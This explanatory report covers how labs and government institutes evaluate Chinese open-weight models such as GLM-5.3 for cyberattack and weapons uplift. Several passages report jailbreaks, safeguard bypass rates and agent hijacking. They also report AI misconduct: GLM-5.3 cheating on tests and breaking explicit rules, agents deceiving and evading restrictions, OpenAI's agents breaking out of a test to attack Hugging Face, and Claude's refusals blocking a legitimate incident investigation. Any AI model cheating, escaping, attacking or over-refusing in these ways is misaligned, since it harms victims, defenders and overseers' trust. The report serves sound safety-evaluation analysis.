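# How AI labs test foreign models for national-security risk, and how far their results can be trusted

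## What is tested, who tests it, and why a lab examines a rival's model

AI companies sometimes test foreign competitors' models to find out whether they could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack or make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. The fullest public case concerns GLM-5.3, a general-purpose coding model that the Beijing company Z.ai (Zhipu AI in China) launched on 14 August 2026. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that day that Z.ai had delayed the model's downloadable release by about two weeks while it finished security assessments and strengthened the safeguards. The US government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published an assessment on 17 September. Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, followed on 29 September with *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues,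 2026), which found that the model could build working attacks on software by itself and that simple techniques got past its safeguards. The security firm Irregular published its own results in October.

### Weights, safeguards and uplift

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that hold what the model has learnt. The developer of a hosted, or closed, model keeps the weights private and lets customers send requests to the model on the company's servers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with the hardware can run the model and alter it. (Open source is slightly different, since it refers to published code.) In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos compares an open model to a helper you take home and a closed one to a helper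 you deal with under a company's control. A model can be available both ways. Z.ai, for example, sells access to GLM-5.3 on its own servers and also offers the weights.

The difference matters a great deal for misuse. A company that hosts a model can watch what customers ask for, ban accounts and fix weaknesses after release, but it can do none of this with a downloaded copy. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai conceded at the launch that it would have no control over how people changed or used the model once the weights were public.

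Model-level safeguards are refusals that the developer trains into the model, while system-level safeguards are the filters, monitoring and access rules that a company runs around a model it hosts. Z.ai announced both kinds for GLM-5.3. It said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks, had built systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and would reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users. Someone who downloads the weights and runs them on a private machine gets only the trained refusals, and even those can be altered.

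Testers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. ExploitBench, for example, is a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 tasks, each built on a known flaw in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model has to turn the flaw into an exploit, a program or input that gives unauthorised access or control.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause grave harm. It may use benchmarks, set the model loose in a simulated company network, or have a researcher work with it for a day. The tester wants to find out the most that a determined person could do with the model. This is harder to measure than performance in ordinary use, which is what product comparisons usually cover, and easier to underestimate.

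The risk a model brings depends on its uplift as well as its capability. Uplift is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have. A chatbot that repeats a standard textbook gives almost no uplift to anyone with access to a library, but one that identifies why a novice's attempt keeps failing might give a lot. Uplift also depends on the user, since an expert may gain little from help that would get a beginner close to succeeding.

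Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what is already possible with other available models and tools. It is similar to uplift but uses a different comparison, so a model can provide large uplift over a search engine and still pose little marginal risk. This happens, for example, when a new model helps a beginner far more than a search engine does, but an equally good model has been free to download for six months.

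Much of the argument over GLM-5.3 is about what "available" means. Anthropic already had a model with similar attack-building ability, Claude Mythos Preview, but gave access only to selected organisations. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that the company is concerned about who can obtain and modify the model as well as about what it can do. On that view, an ability that existed only in a restricted model still counts as new when people outside those organisations can get it. A critic could reply that a serious attacker might have had other routes to the same ability, which the comparison would then have to include.

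### Other worries about foreign models

"National-security risk" covers several complaints about Chinese AI that have little to do with helping an attacker:

- **Data sent abroad.** A hosted service receives whatever its users type. Running the weights at home removes that route, though perhaps not every route. Colville, in *Closing in on Mythos 5*, mentions a case in which Alibaba's Qwen models contacted the company's servers without permission; follow-up research suggests this was probably accidental.
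- **State propaganda.** The model may repeat a government's line to people who take it for a neutral source.
- **Hijacked agents.** An agent is a model that carries out a series of actions with tools such as a browser or an email account. Someone can plant instructions in a web page or a message and so turn the agent against the person it works for.
- **Hidden flaws.** The model may contain a weakness, planted or accidental, that shows itself only under particular conditions.

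Dependence could be another concern. In a November 2026 joint report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares them to the Huawei and ZTE equipment that American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked, and that Congress later had to pay to remove. The committee also warns that Chinese models can behave in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss.

Unlike all of these, the risk studied here is misuse, which can harm people who never chose to use the model. A company that fears propaganda or hijacking can protect itself by using a different model, but avoiding GLM-5.3 doesn't protect a hospital from an attacker who uses it to break into the hospital's network. Advice against adopting Chinese models, or a ban on them in government offices, may therefore be a sensible response to the worries in the list, but it does very little about misuse.

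Published tests often mix the two. CAISI's report on the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which came out on 30 September 2025, is the clearest instance. CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The findings run across performance, price, security, censorship and popularity:

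| What CAISI examined | What it found | Bears on misuse by an attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Best US model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model | Yes, for the cyber tasks |
| Cost | One US model cost 35% less on average for similar performance | Only indirectly |
| Agent hijacking | Agents on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions | No, the user is the victim |
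| Jailbreaking (getting past refusals by clever prompting) | 94% of overtly malicious requests answered, against 8% for US models | Yes |
| Chinese Communist Party narratives | Four times as many inaccurate or misleading ones as US models | No |
| Adoption | Downloads up nearly 1,000% since January 2025 | Only indirectly |

The listed findings include nothing about data sent abroad or hidden flaws, although CAISI's mandate includes security vulnerabilities in foreign systems. The test method may partly explain these omissions. TechRepublic reports that CAISI ran the models from local copies of the weights, not through DeepSeek's service. Such a test can't show what the service does with customers' data.

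Only two of the six rows directly address whether DeepSeek's models would help an attacker. They show that the models were easy to talk into harmful tasks but comparatively poor at the cyber ones. A year later, Anthropic was alarmed by the combination of weak safeguards and an ability close to that of its own restricted model.

Besides simulating attacks, Irregular checked whether GLM-5.3 followed its instructions, and found that it repeatedly broke an explicit rule against reproducing code from memory. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, Reuters had already counted at least 20 studies and evaluations of deception, concealed failures or evasion of restrictions by agents running on Chinese models, but found no evidence that any agent had escaped its operators' control. Such conduct is a problem for whoever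 deploys the model, and also for the tester, because a model that cheats can get a score it hasn't earned.

### Who does the testing

Developers are the first to test a model because they have it before anyone else. On the day it launched GLM-5.3, Z.ai published the model's results on two cyber benchmarks alongside those of its American competitors, before anyone outside the company had verified them. According to the article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai released the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, told Reuters that to his knowledge no Chinese lab had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying an open release. DeepSeek has also compared its model with competitors' models. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* cites a figure in DeepSeek's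 technical papers that puts its model's jailbreak rate at up to three times that of comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI.

Such disclosures are rare. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found a published safety result that it could match to a specific model in 31 cases, or 3.6%, The Indian Express reports in *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Only nine of those results were public at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 releases.

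The number reflects published results, and companies may have run other tests in private. SemiAnalysis looked for specific results on matters such as harmful output, jailbreaks, privacy or dangerous capabilities, and gave no credit for a general statement that a company had tested its model. Arab48 (2026), in *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين*, reports that the total comprises 741 product models and 116 research models, and that SemiAnalysis did not extend a main model's result to its other sizes and versions. A developer that publishes one thorough evaluation for a family of ten models therefore scores one in ten. SemiAnalysis warned against using the companies' shares to rank their safety.

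The 3.6% figure also does not show that Chinese developers disclose less than American ones, because SemiAnalysis gave no comparable US figure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their major launches, but nobody seems to have counted their minor releases by the same rule. A more relevant SemiAnalysis finding is that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public dangerous-capability tests spanning cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. Outsiders who want such results for a Chinese model will usually have to run the tests themselves.

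Government institutes have taken on much of that work. CAISI's GLM-5.3 report is part of a series. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covered the preceding model and was published on 8 July, about three weeks after that model's release. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tracked the cyber abilities of leading models since 2023, according to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The two institutes jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a week after the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3 and four days before its weights were due. To compare Kimi K3 with closed American models, the institutes ran the American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, which an ordinary customer can't do.

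Japan's AI Safety Institute also tested Chinese models. On 2 October, after testing GLM-5.2, it concluded that advanced ability to write attack code had spread only to a limited extent among open-weight models. On 30 October it published a markedly higher result for GLM-5.3, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reports in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*. China describes the China AI Safety and Development Association as its counterpart to these institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI*, found that in June 2025 the association mainly represented China abroad and did not appear to be set up to test frontier models itself.

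Private evaluators are the third group. Irregular tested the officially released GLM-5.3 in 13 simulated attack scenarios, and the model completed three at least once and refused none, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Mindgard, which helps organisations defend their AI systems, spent a week getting past the refusals of Moonshot's Kimi 2.6. It says it reported this to Moonshot and got no reply.

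The remaining testers are competing labs, such as Anthropic, which tested GLM-5.3. Unlike most outsiders, Anthropic had a restricted model of similar ability and staff who had already tested that model. It also had a stake in the outcome that neither CAISI nor Irregular has in quite the same form.

### What a lab gets from testing a rival

Anthropic's most prominent stated reason for testing rivals' models is to track the threat. It had released Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a programme for trusted defenders, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. That head start ends when a similar model becomes available without the restrictions, and Anthropic can't know when this has happened unless it tests what others release. Fasano and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as such a model.

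Testing a rival also helps a lab set its own safeguards. Refusals can hinder honest users. When OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face in July, safeguards on leading closed models blocked Hugging Face's attempts to analyse the attack, and the company turned to GLM-5.2. If an open-weight model gives the same help as Claude, a lab has to ask whether its own refusals still stop attackers or mostly inconvenience defenders. The lab might loosen its safeguards for some customers, or it might equally decide that the threat has grown and tighten them. Some labs' written safety rules take competitors' models into account.

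A lab that is considering publishing its own weights, as OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind have done, has a related reason to test rivals' models. It can't recall weights once people have downloaded them, so before publishing it will want to know how much risk its model would add beyond that of the open models already available. To answer this same marginal-risk question, the lab has to test its competitors' open models alongside its own.

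A lab's test also gives government officials a result to consider beside CAISI's. Axios reported when GLM-5.3 launched that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models, and three days later OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open-weight models with cyber skills near the state of the art. How far Chinese models lag has itself become a policy matter. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, arguing that any slowdown in democracies will be "limited by the lead that US companies have" over authoritarian regimes. Anyone who accepts that argument needs an estimate of the lead, and tests of Chinese models are one way to get it.

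Finally, a lab may gain commercially or politically from what it finds. Open-weight models tend to be cheaper than closed ones, and a customer who runs one on their own hardware stops paying for access to Claude or ChatGPT. In July more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. Anthropic did not sign, and days later Amodei publicly disputed the claim that such models make safeguards easier to develop. NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month* reports that in February Anthropic also accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, but not Z.ai, of using some 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their models on Claude's answers. A DeepSeek engineer, meanwhile, rejected Amodei's call for a slower pace because he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable.

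## Deciding what result would count as a national-security risk

A lab that stands to gain from an alarming result should decide before testing what would count as a national-security risk, because a high score alone doesn't establish one. According to Kumari, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, only six fewer than Claude Mythos Preview. That result is good evidence of what the model can do, but it doesn't show who will use the model, what those people would have done without it, or how many hospitals will have fixed their software by the time they use it.

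The claim that a model poses a national-security risk needs four premises:

1. The model can do the harmful task. The evidence is a test on that task, or on something close to it, under conditions like those an attacker would work in.
2. Likely attackers can obtain the model and run it. This takes facts about licences, hardware and prices, and some idea of who the attackers are.
3. They could not already do the task as cheaply. Here the tester has to know what the same people can achieve with other models, ordinary hacking tools or hired help.
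4. Defenders do not gain enough from the model to cancel the harm. This depends on how quickly defenders take up the model and fix what they find with it, compared with how quickly attackers use it.

Suppose someone is 95% sure that a model can build exploits and 70% sure of each of the other three premises. If they treat the four premises as independent, they should be about 33% sure that all four hold (0.95 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). Even if testing made them certain that the model can build exploits, that figure would rise only to 34%. The premises aren't independent, and a government might reasonably act on a one-in-three chance of serious harm. But past a certain point, more testing of the model's ability strengthens the argument only slightly.

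A capability test gives direct evidence of whether a model can do a task. If the tester runs other models on the same test, it can also help show whether attackers already had an alternative. Anthropic made this comparison on an internal benchmark in which a model has to take control of a program's execution. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports success rates of 4% for GLM-5.3, 6% for Mythos, and zero for the open-weight models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. GLM-5.3 succeeded on only four of 100 tasks, but this suggests that the ability was new among models anyone can download. The comparison leaves out attackers who hire an exploit writer or buy a finished exploit, and no capability test measures how quickly a hospital installs updates.

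### Threat models

A threat model briefly describes who could cause a harm, whom or what they would attack, what stops them now and what damage would follow. OpenAI, quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI admits new models likely to pose 'high' cybersecurity risk*, describes threat modelling as identifying how people could weaponise a model's abilities, where different attackers get stuck and how a model might help them. The point where attackers get stuck, called the bottleneck, largely determines which test is worth running.

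One example of a cyber threat is a criminal group that extorts money from hospitals. Its members can move around a network once they are inside, but none of them can write an exploit. They target hospitals that have not yet fixed a flaw in their network equipment that the manufacturer has announced. The harm is cancelled operations and lost records. To test a model for this threat, a lab would give it the public description of such a flaw and see whether it produces a working exploit within a few days, with no more help than the group could supply. Anthropic ran a fairly similar trial, in which the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two publicly known flaws into an exploit for $20.40. Testing whether the model can find new flaws in a well-defended browser would be much less relevant to this group, however impressive the result.

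A test will mislead if its designers are wrong about what limits attackers. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a company blog post, points out that CyberGym's researchers counted 759 raw crashes in their benchmark work but only 9 confirmed zero-days (flaws that the software's maker didn't know about) after people sorted through them. If attackers are short of people to do this sorting, a model that produces more crashes helps them little.

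Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that most of the criminal economy has no single bottleneck, but that private AI agents could transform it by helping with many tasks. He imagines attackers managing teams of agents that break into a network, stay there and spread, while the humans check on them occasionally. A tester who agrees with Saxe would give more weight to long attacks with little supervision than to single exploits, and would have become concerned one model earlier.

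In a biological example, the actor might be someone with basic laboratory training who wants to make a known pathogen and release it in public. The main obstacle could well be practical skill rather than information, in which case a written quiz would miss most of what matters. The AI lab would need to compare how beginners with and without the model perform on a harmless task that requires similar skills.

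Labs have some evidence about who tries to misuse AI models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyber operations and biological misuse. But the people behind these operations chose a service that Anthropic could monitor. People who run a private copy of a model instead may be more careful or better funded, and Anthropic has no comparable evidence about them.

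### The cost of running a very large model

Tom's Hardware objects that few people can run GLM-5.3 at a useful speed. The model has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Tom's Hardware estimates that the weights alone take up 306 GB of graphics memory, and that the text the model is working on needs a similar amount. Running it would take something like eight Nvidia H200 chips, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Renting them costs $3.79 an hour each, or about $30 an hour in total. At 100 tokens (word fragments) a second, generating 100 million tokens would take eleven and a half days and cost $8,422. Tom's Hardware concludes that the expense may be the biggest hurdle for a would-be attacker.

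At $8,422, the attack may well be too expensive for a teenager working alone, but a state could easily afford it and an established extortion group could probably find the money. The estimate also assumes that the rented chips handle one request at a time. Servers of this kind normally handle many at once, so an attacker running several agents in parallel would pay much less per token.

An attacker can also avoid renting the hardware. Z.ai released the weights under the permissive MIT licence, so other companies can host the model and sell access to it. Anthropic's $20.40 trial used a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, at Z.ai's own prices, and Tom's Hardware estimates that the money bought between 100 and 300 million tokens. The rented cluster would cost about 400 times as much for the same number of tokens or fewer. The comparison is imperfect because Flash is a weaker model and many of the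 hosted tokens may have been text that it read rather than wrote. Still, it shows that cost rules out fewer attackers than the price of the full model suggests. Removing the model's refusals need not add much to the cost either, since several developers published altered copies within days of the launch.

But the company running a hosted copy can also see requests and block customers, so an attacker who uses GLM-5.3 the cheapest way might be monitored. One who wants privacy has to pay for hardware or settle for a smaller model. A threat model should therefore specify which route the attacker takes, and the lab should test the version available by that route, because a result for the full GLM-5.3 may not apply to Flash.

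### Absolute thresholds and marginal risk

An absolute threshold is a level of ability that counts as dangerous no matter who else has it. A marginal test measures what the model adds to the tools already available. In *Red Lines*, a report for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, Remler (2026) argues for absolute thresholds. He writes that a Chinese system that can run a cyber campaign by itself threatens the United States whether or not an American system is better. He also argues that policy based on rankings leads to complacency when the American lead grows and defeatism when it shrinks.

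Remler's complaint is about measuring how far Chinese models trail American ones, which is a different comparison from marginal risk. CAISI, for instance, found GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. This is useful to someone following the race, but they can't tell from it whether GLM-5.2 is dangerous unless they already know whether Opus 4.6 was, and what attackers could get out of Opus 4.6 with its safeguards in place.

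The case for measuring marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what is already available, is that restricting a model achieves little if attackers can download an equal one. The comparison should include cost as well as ability, because a model can add to the risk simply by being cheaper. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 rivalled Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at agentic tasks while costing roughly half as much to run.

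Small marginal risks can add up as the set of available tools grows. Suppose a beginner has a 5% chance of completing some dangerous project with the tools that existed before modern AI, and each of five successive open-weight models adds four percentage points. Every developer can truthfully call its model's marginal risk small, yet after the fifth release the beginner's chance is 25%.

OpenAI deals with this by using a fixed baseline. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for handling dangerous abilities in its models, sets the comparison for biological and chemical weapons as unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Open-weight models released since then don't count as something the attacker already had. The drawback is that a model can cross the risk threshold while adding nothing to what people can download today. A careful tester would report both comparisons, because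 the fixed baseline better shows how dangerous the world has become, while a comparison with today's alternatives better shows what withholding this one model would achieve.

Whichever comparison a lab prefers, choosing it before a model is released saves time. Remler wants the US Department of Commerce to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each advanced Chinese model's release. The department had published only three assessments by June, all weeks or months late, and it will not meet a 72-hour deadline if officials wait until after the release to start debating the threshold.

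### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI closely tracks an ability only if it meets five criteria: it could plausibly lead to harm, tests can measure it, the harm would be severe, people could not cause that harm with existing tools, and the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The fourth criterion means that the definition covers only risk beyond what existing tools already pose. The criteria take defenders into account only in judging whether the harm could be remedied.

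For each tracked ability OpenAI sets two levels. A High model significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, while a Critical one opens a route with no ready precedent. In slightly shortened form, the April 2025 definitions are:

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with 2021 tools, to people with basic relevant training, so that they can create known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat; or, with access to equipment, completes all the engineering or synthesis of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention |
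| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant flaws | Finds zero-days of all severity levels and builds working exploits for them in many hardened critical systems without human intervention; or devises and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone |

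OpenAI sets neither level for nuclear and radiological help. It lists this as a research category, where it would respond by heightening safeguards in consultation with the US government, partly because the information is classified. Anthropic also uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones.

These definitions may not last. In May, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, but in August Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework. OpenAI was still using the Critical level on 1 September, when it applied that level to its model Astra.

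The labs wrote these thresholds for their own models, and the duties that go with them bind nobody else. If a model of OpenAI's is High, OpenAI must have strong safeguards before release. If a model still in development is Critical, OpenAI must halt further work until it has specified adequate ones. Z.ai has promised nothing of the kind. The descriptions of ability are easier to transfer, because most of them concern what some person could do with a model, whoever made it. (OpenAI's High level for AI that speeds up AI research is an exception, since it refers to the productivity of OpenAI's own researchers.)

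GLM-5.3 seems to come close to the High threshold for cybersecurity. In one day, with less than an hour of a researcher's attention, it found several previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into a working exploit. To reach the Critical threshold, it would have to produce exploits for many hardened systems without human intervention, and a few sessions with researchers fall well short of showing that it can.

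But the definitions depend heavily on phrases such as "reasonably hardened", which people read differently. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July and attacked Hugging Face, outside experts disagreed over whether the company's models had already reached Critical. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who said that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Another expert thought that, to count as Critical, a model might have to show a more severe exploit, such as one giving control of a computer's operating system. OpenAI had been treating its newest model, GPT-5.6, as High. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that the company ran further evaluations before deciding that Astra was Critical. A lab that applies these levels to a rival's model will usually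 know less about it than OpenAI knew about Astra, so it ought to publish how it read the definitions along with the result.

### When a competitor's model has weaker safeguards

A test result for a rival's model can also change what the tester must do with its own model. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* states that the company may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the risks have changed. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

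Testing the rival's model is the natural way to confirm that the risks have changed. If OpenAI found that a Chinese model was High and poorly guarded, it would have a warning for the public and also grounds for relaxing its own rules, which could mean fewer refusals for paying customers and faster releases. The finding could still be true, but this commercial interest is a good reason to want confirmation from a body with no product to sell. For GLM-5.3, that confirmation was available because CAISI had published its assessment twelve days before Anthropic did.

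The clause relies on an argument about marginal risk, which holds only up to the unguarded model's level of ability. The availability of GLM-5.3 might justify fewer refusals on tasks it can do, but could not justify removing the safeguards from a much more capable model.

Each lab that relaxes its safeguards could also give the next lab a reason to relax its own. The promise to stay more protective should slow this down, though perhaps not by much. If the promise means more protective than the rival, GLM-5.3 sets a low standard, since Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

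Earlier versions of other companies' frameworks made related allowances. Anthropic's 2024 policy allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones, in which case it would also press the US government to regulate. In 2025, Google DeepMind presented some of its measures as recommendations to the whole industry, arguing that they protect society much less if only one company adopts them. Meta's 2025 framework based its threshold on whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. A competitor's release could therefore take a Meta model below the threshold without a separate clause, because Meta's model would no longer be the only one that enabled that outcome. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework influenced its own five criteria.

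### Whether defenders gain enough

People can accept everything Anthropic says about GLM-5.3's abilities and still deny that its release did net harm. The best-known case for open weights, the July 2026 letter from more than 70 companies, came before Z.ai launched the model. According to CBS News, the signatories conceded that open-weight models carry "real and distinct risks" but argued that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparably capable models to detect attacks, simulate them and respond. They added that open models let people find and fix more vulnerabilities.

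Hugging Face's experience that month supports the letter's signatories, since Claude's safeguards had misclassified the company's investigation as an attack. But the signatories have interests of their own. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips people use to run open models.

Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic judge that GLM-5.3's lax safeguards significantly increase the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors, but they grant that the same capabilities can help people secure their systems. Anthropic's own Glasswing programme is strong evidence of this, since its trusted defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The two camps differ mainly over timing. Glasswing's members had at least four months with Mythos before GLM-5.3's weights came out, while Z.ai gave selected security partners about two weeks. Two weeks leaves little time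 for repairs, and attackers can still exploit a vulnerability that defenders have found but not repaired.

To settle the dispute, someone would have to measure how quickly owners of software install fixes once a model has found the flaws, and how quickly attackers with the same model exploit them. Records of actual attacks would help too. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, relays an observation by Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter *Interconnects*. By 6 October, more than a month after the weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. (According to Kumari, Anthropic asked for independent government testing and for safeguards on models with advanced cyber abilities.)

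Lambert's point is evidence against predictions of a wave of disasters within weeks. It is weaker evidence against a slower rise in harm, because a month is a short time, victims will rarely know which model an attacker used, and no company monitors the private copies.

The argument that a model helps defenders more than attackers is also much stronger for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. A hospital and its attacker can use the same model to find the same flaw, and the hospital can then fix it. A model that can help make a pathogen doesn't give a public-health agency a similarly quick fix. OpenAI's Critical definition for biology includes the scarcity of societal safeguards as part of the danger. So a lab that concludes that GLM-5.3's cyber abilities help defenders more than attackers would need different evidence to make the same claim about biology.

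An article in Lawfare calls keeping these models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urges governments to put less effort into guardrails and export bans and more into improving the security of public and private systems. If governments did that well, a given score on an exploit test would represent a smaller risk than it does today.

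## Obtaining the model and drawing out its full ability

Once a lab has decided what result would worry it, it has to run the model well enough to get that result if the model is capable of it. Testers call this elicitation. They try to bring out the model's full ability through settings, tools, prompts, time or further training. Elicitation is harder with a competitor's model than with the lab's own, because the lab has little experience of running it and usually can't ask the engineers who built it. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, the model before GLM-5.3, is a good example because it lists its main choices in an appendix.

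### Downloading the weights or using the hosted service

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights from Hugging Face and ran them on cloud servers under its own control. It did not use Z.ai's service or other companies that host the model, and it warns that tests run through those services might give different results, especially on security and safeguards. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) also reports on a self-hosted copy. The nonprofit SaferAI, whose findings appear in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, used Z.ai's service instead.

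With a hosted service, the tester doesn't have to pay for hardware, and the people who know the model best have already configured it. But the tester is measuring the whole service, which may behave differently from the model alone. If a request fails, it can be hard to tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked it. The developer can update the model during the test and also receives every question, so a private benchmark may not stay private and could end up in the next model's training data. The tester also usually can't remove the model's refusals or retrain it freely.

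Testing a downloaded copy can't show how well Z.ai's filters and monitoring protect the service that most people use. The tester also has to set everything up, and a mistake may lower the score without producing a visible error.

The choice of route partly depends on timing. UK AISI and CAISI assessed Kimi K3 a week after its launch, when the weights were not yet available, and the way the model was hosted limited them to a selection of cyber tests. They estimated its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, so the estimate has a larger margin of error than those for every other model, which drew on a wider range of tasks. The GLM-5.2 report is much fuller, but it took longer. It is dated 8 July, and NIST lists its release date as 17 July, a month after the model became publicly available to download.

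Competing labs that weren't among Z.ai's security partners faced the same choice with GLM-5.3. During the two weeks before its weights came out, they could use the ordinary service or wait. It is probably best to run a quick test through the service and repeat it on the weights when they come out. If the two results differ a lot, either the service or the local set-up is changing the model's behaviour.

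### Precision, settings and prompts

A tester who has the weights must next choose their numerical precision, which is the number of digits the computer keeps for each one. The 16-bit version of a model uses two bytes of memory per weight, and the 8-bit version, called FP8, uses one. Irregular gives GLM-5.2's size as 750 billion parameters, so the weights take up about 1,500 GB at 16 bits and 750 GB at 8. Rounding weights to a lower precision, called quantisation, makes a model much cheaper to run but can make it slightly worse.

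CAISI ran the FP8 version because Z.ai appears to serve that version to its own customers, according to a listing on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models. This is a reasonable choice for a misuse test, since attackers would also want to halve their hardware costs. Low precision doesn't always degrade a model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open-weight models that the company trained to work with most of their weights rounded to about four bits, so testing them at 16 bits would gain nothing.

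CAISI used the settings Z.ai recommends for how much text the model can consider at once, how long its answers can be, how randomly it chooses words and how much it reasons before answering. The amount of reasoning can greatly affect a model's score. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for schools, gpt-oss-120b scored 50.4% at its lowest reasoning setting and 92.5% at its highest.

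Good settings for one model can be bad for another. OpenAI tells developers to delete gpt-oss's reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation, while CAISI, following Z.ai's advice, kept GLM-5.2's. A lab that ran both models with the same setting would probably handicap one of them. A lab that has built its testing software around its own models could easily make this mistake.

Even the wording of the instructions affected GLM-5.2's scores. For the mathematics benchmarks, CAISI used a prompt published by Z.ai that asks the model for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. The prompt contains no mathematical help, but scores were 5–10% lower without it. CAISI doesn't explain the difference. Z.ai may have trained the model on answers in this format, or the format may have made correct answers easier for the grading software to find.

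The effect was large enough to change rankings. With the prompt, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on one set of competition problems and 97.8% on another, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 97.1% and 95.7%. If GLM-5.2's scores had been 5% lower, it would have ranked below Claude on both. Z.ai had published this prompt on the model's download page, but testers may have to find the best prompts for cyber and biology themselves.

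### Reproducing the developer's scores

CAISI reran two benchmarks for which Z.ai had published results: GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the 2026 AIME. It did this to rule out configuration errors and to verify that the FP8 version was not significantly worse, and it reproduced Z.ai's scores on both. Matching scores suggest that the tester is running the model about as well as its developer does, but they don't show that the developer ran it as well as possible.

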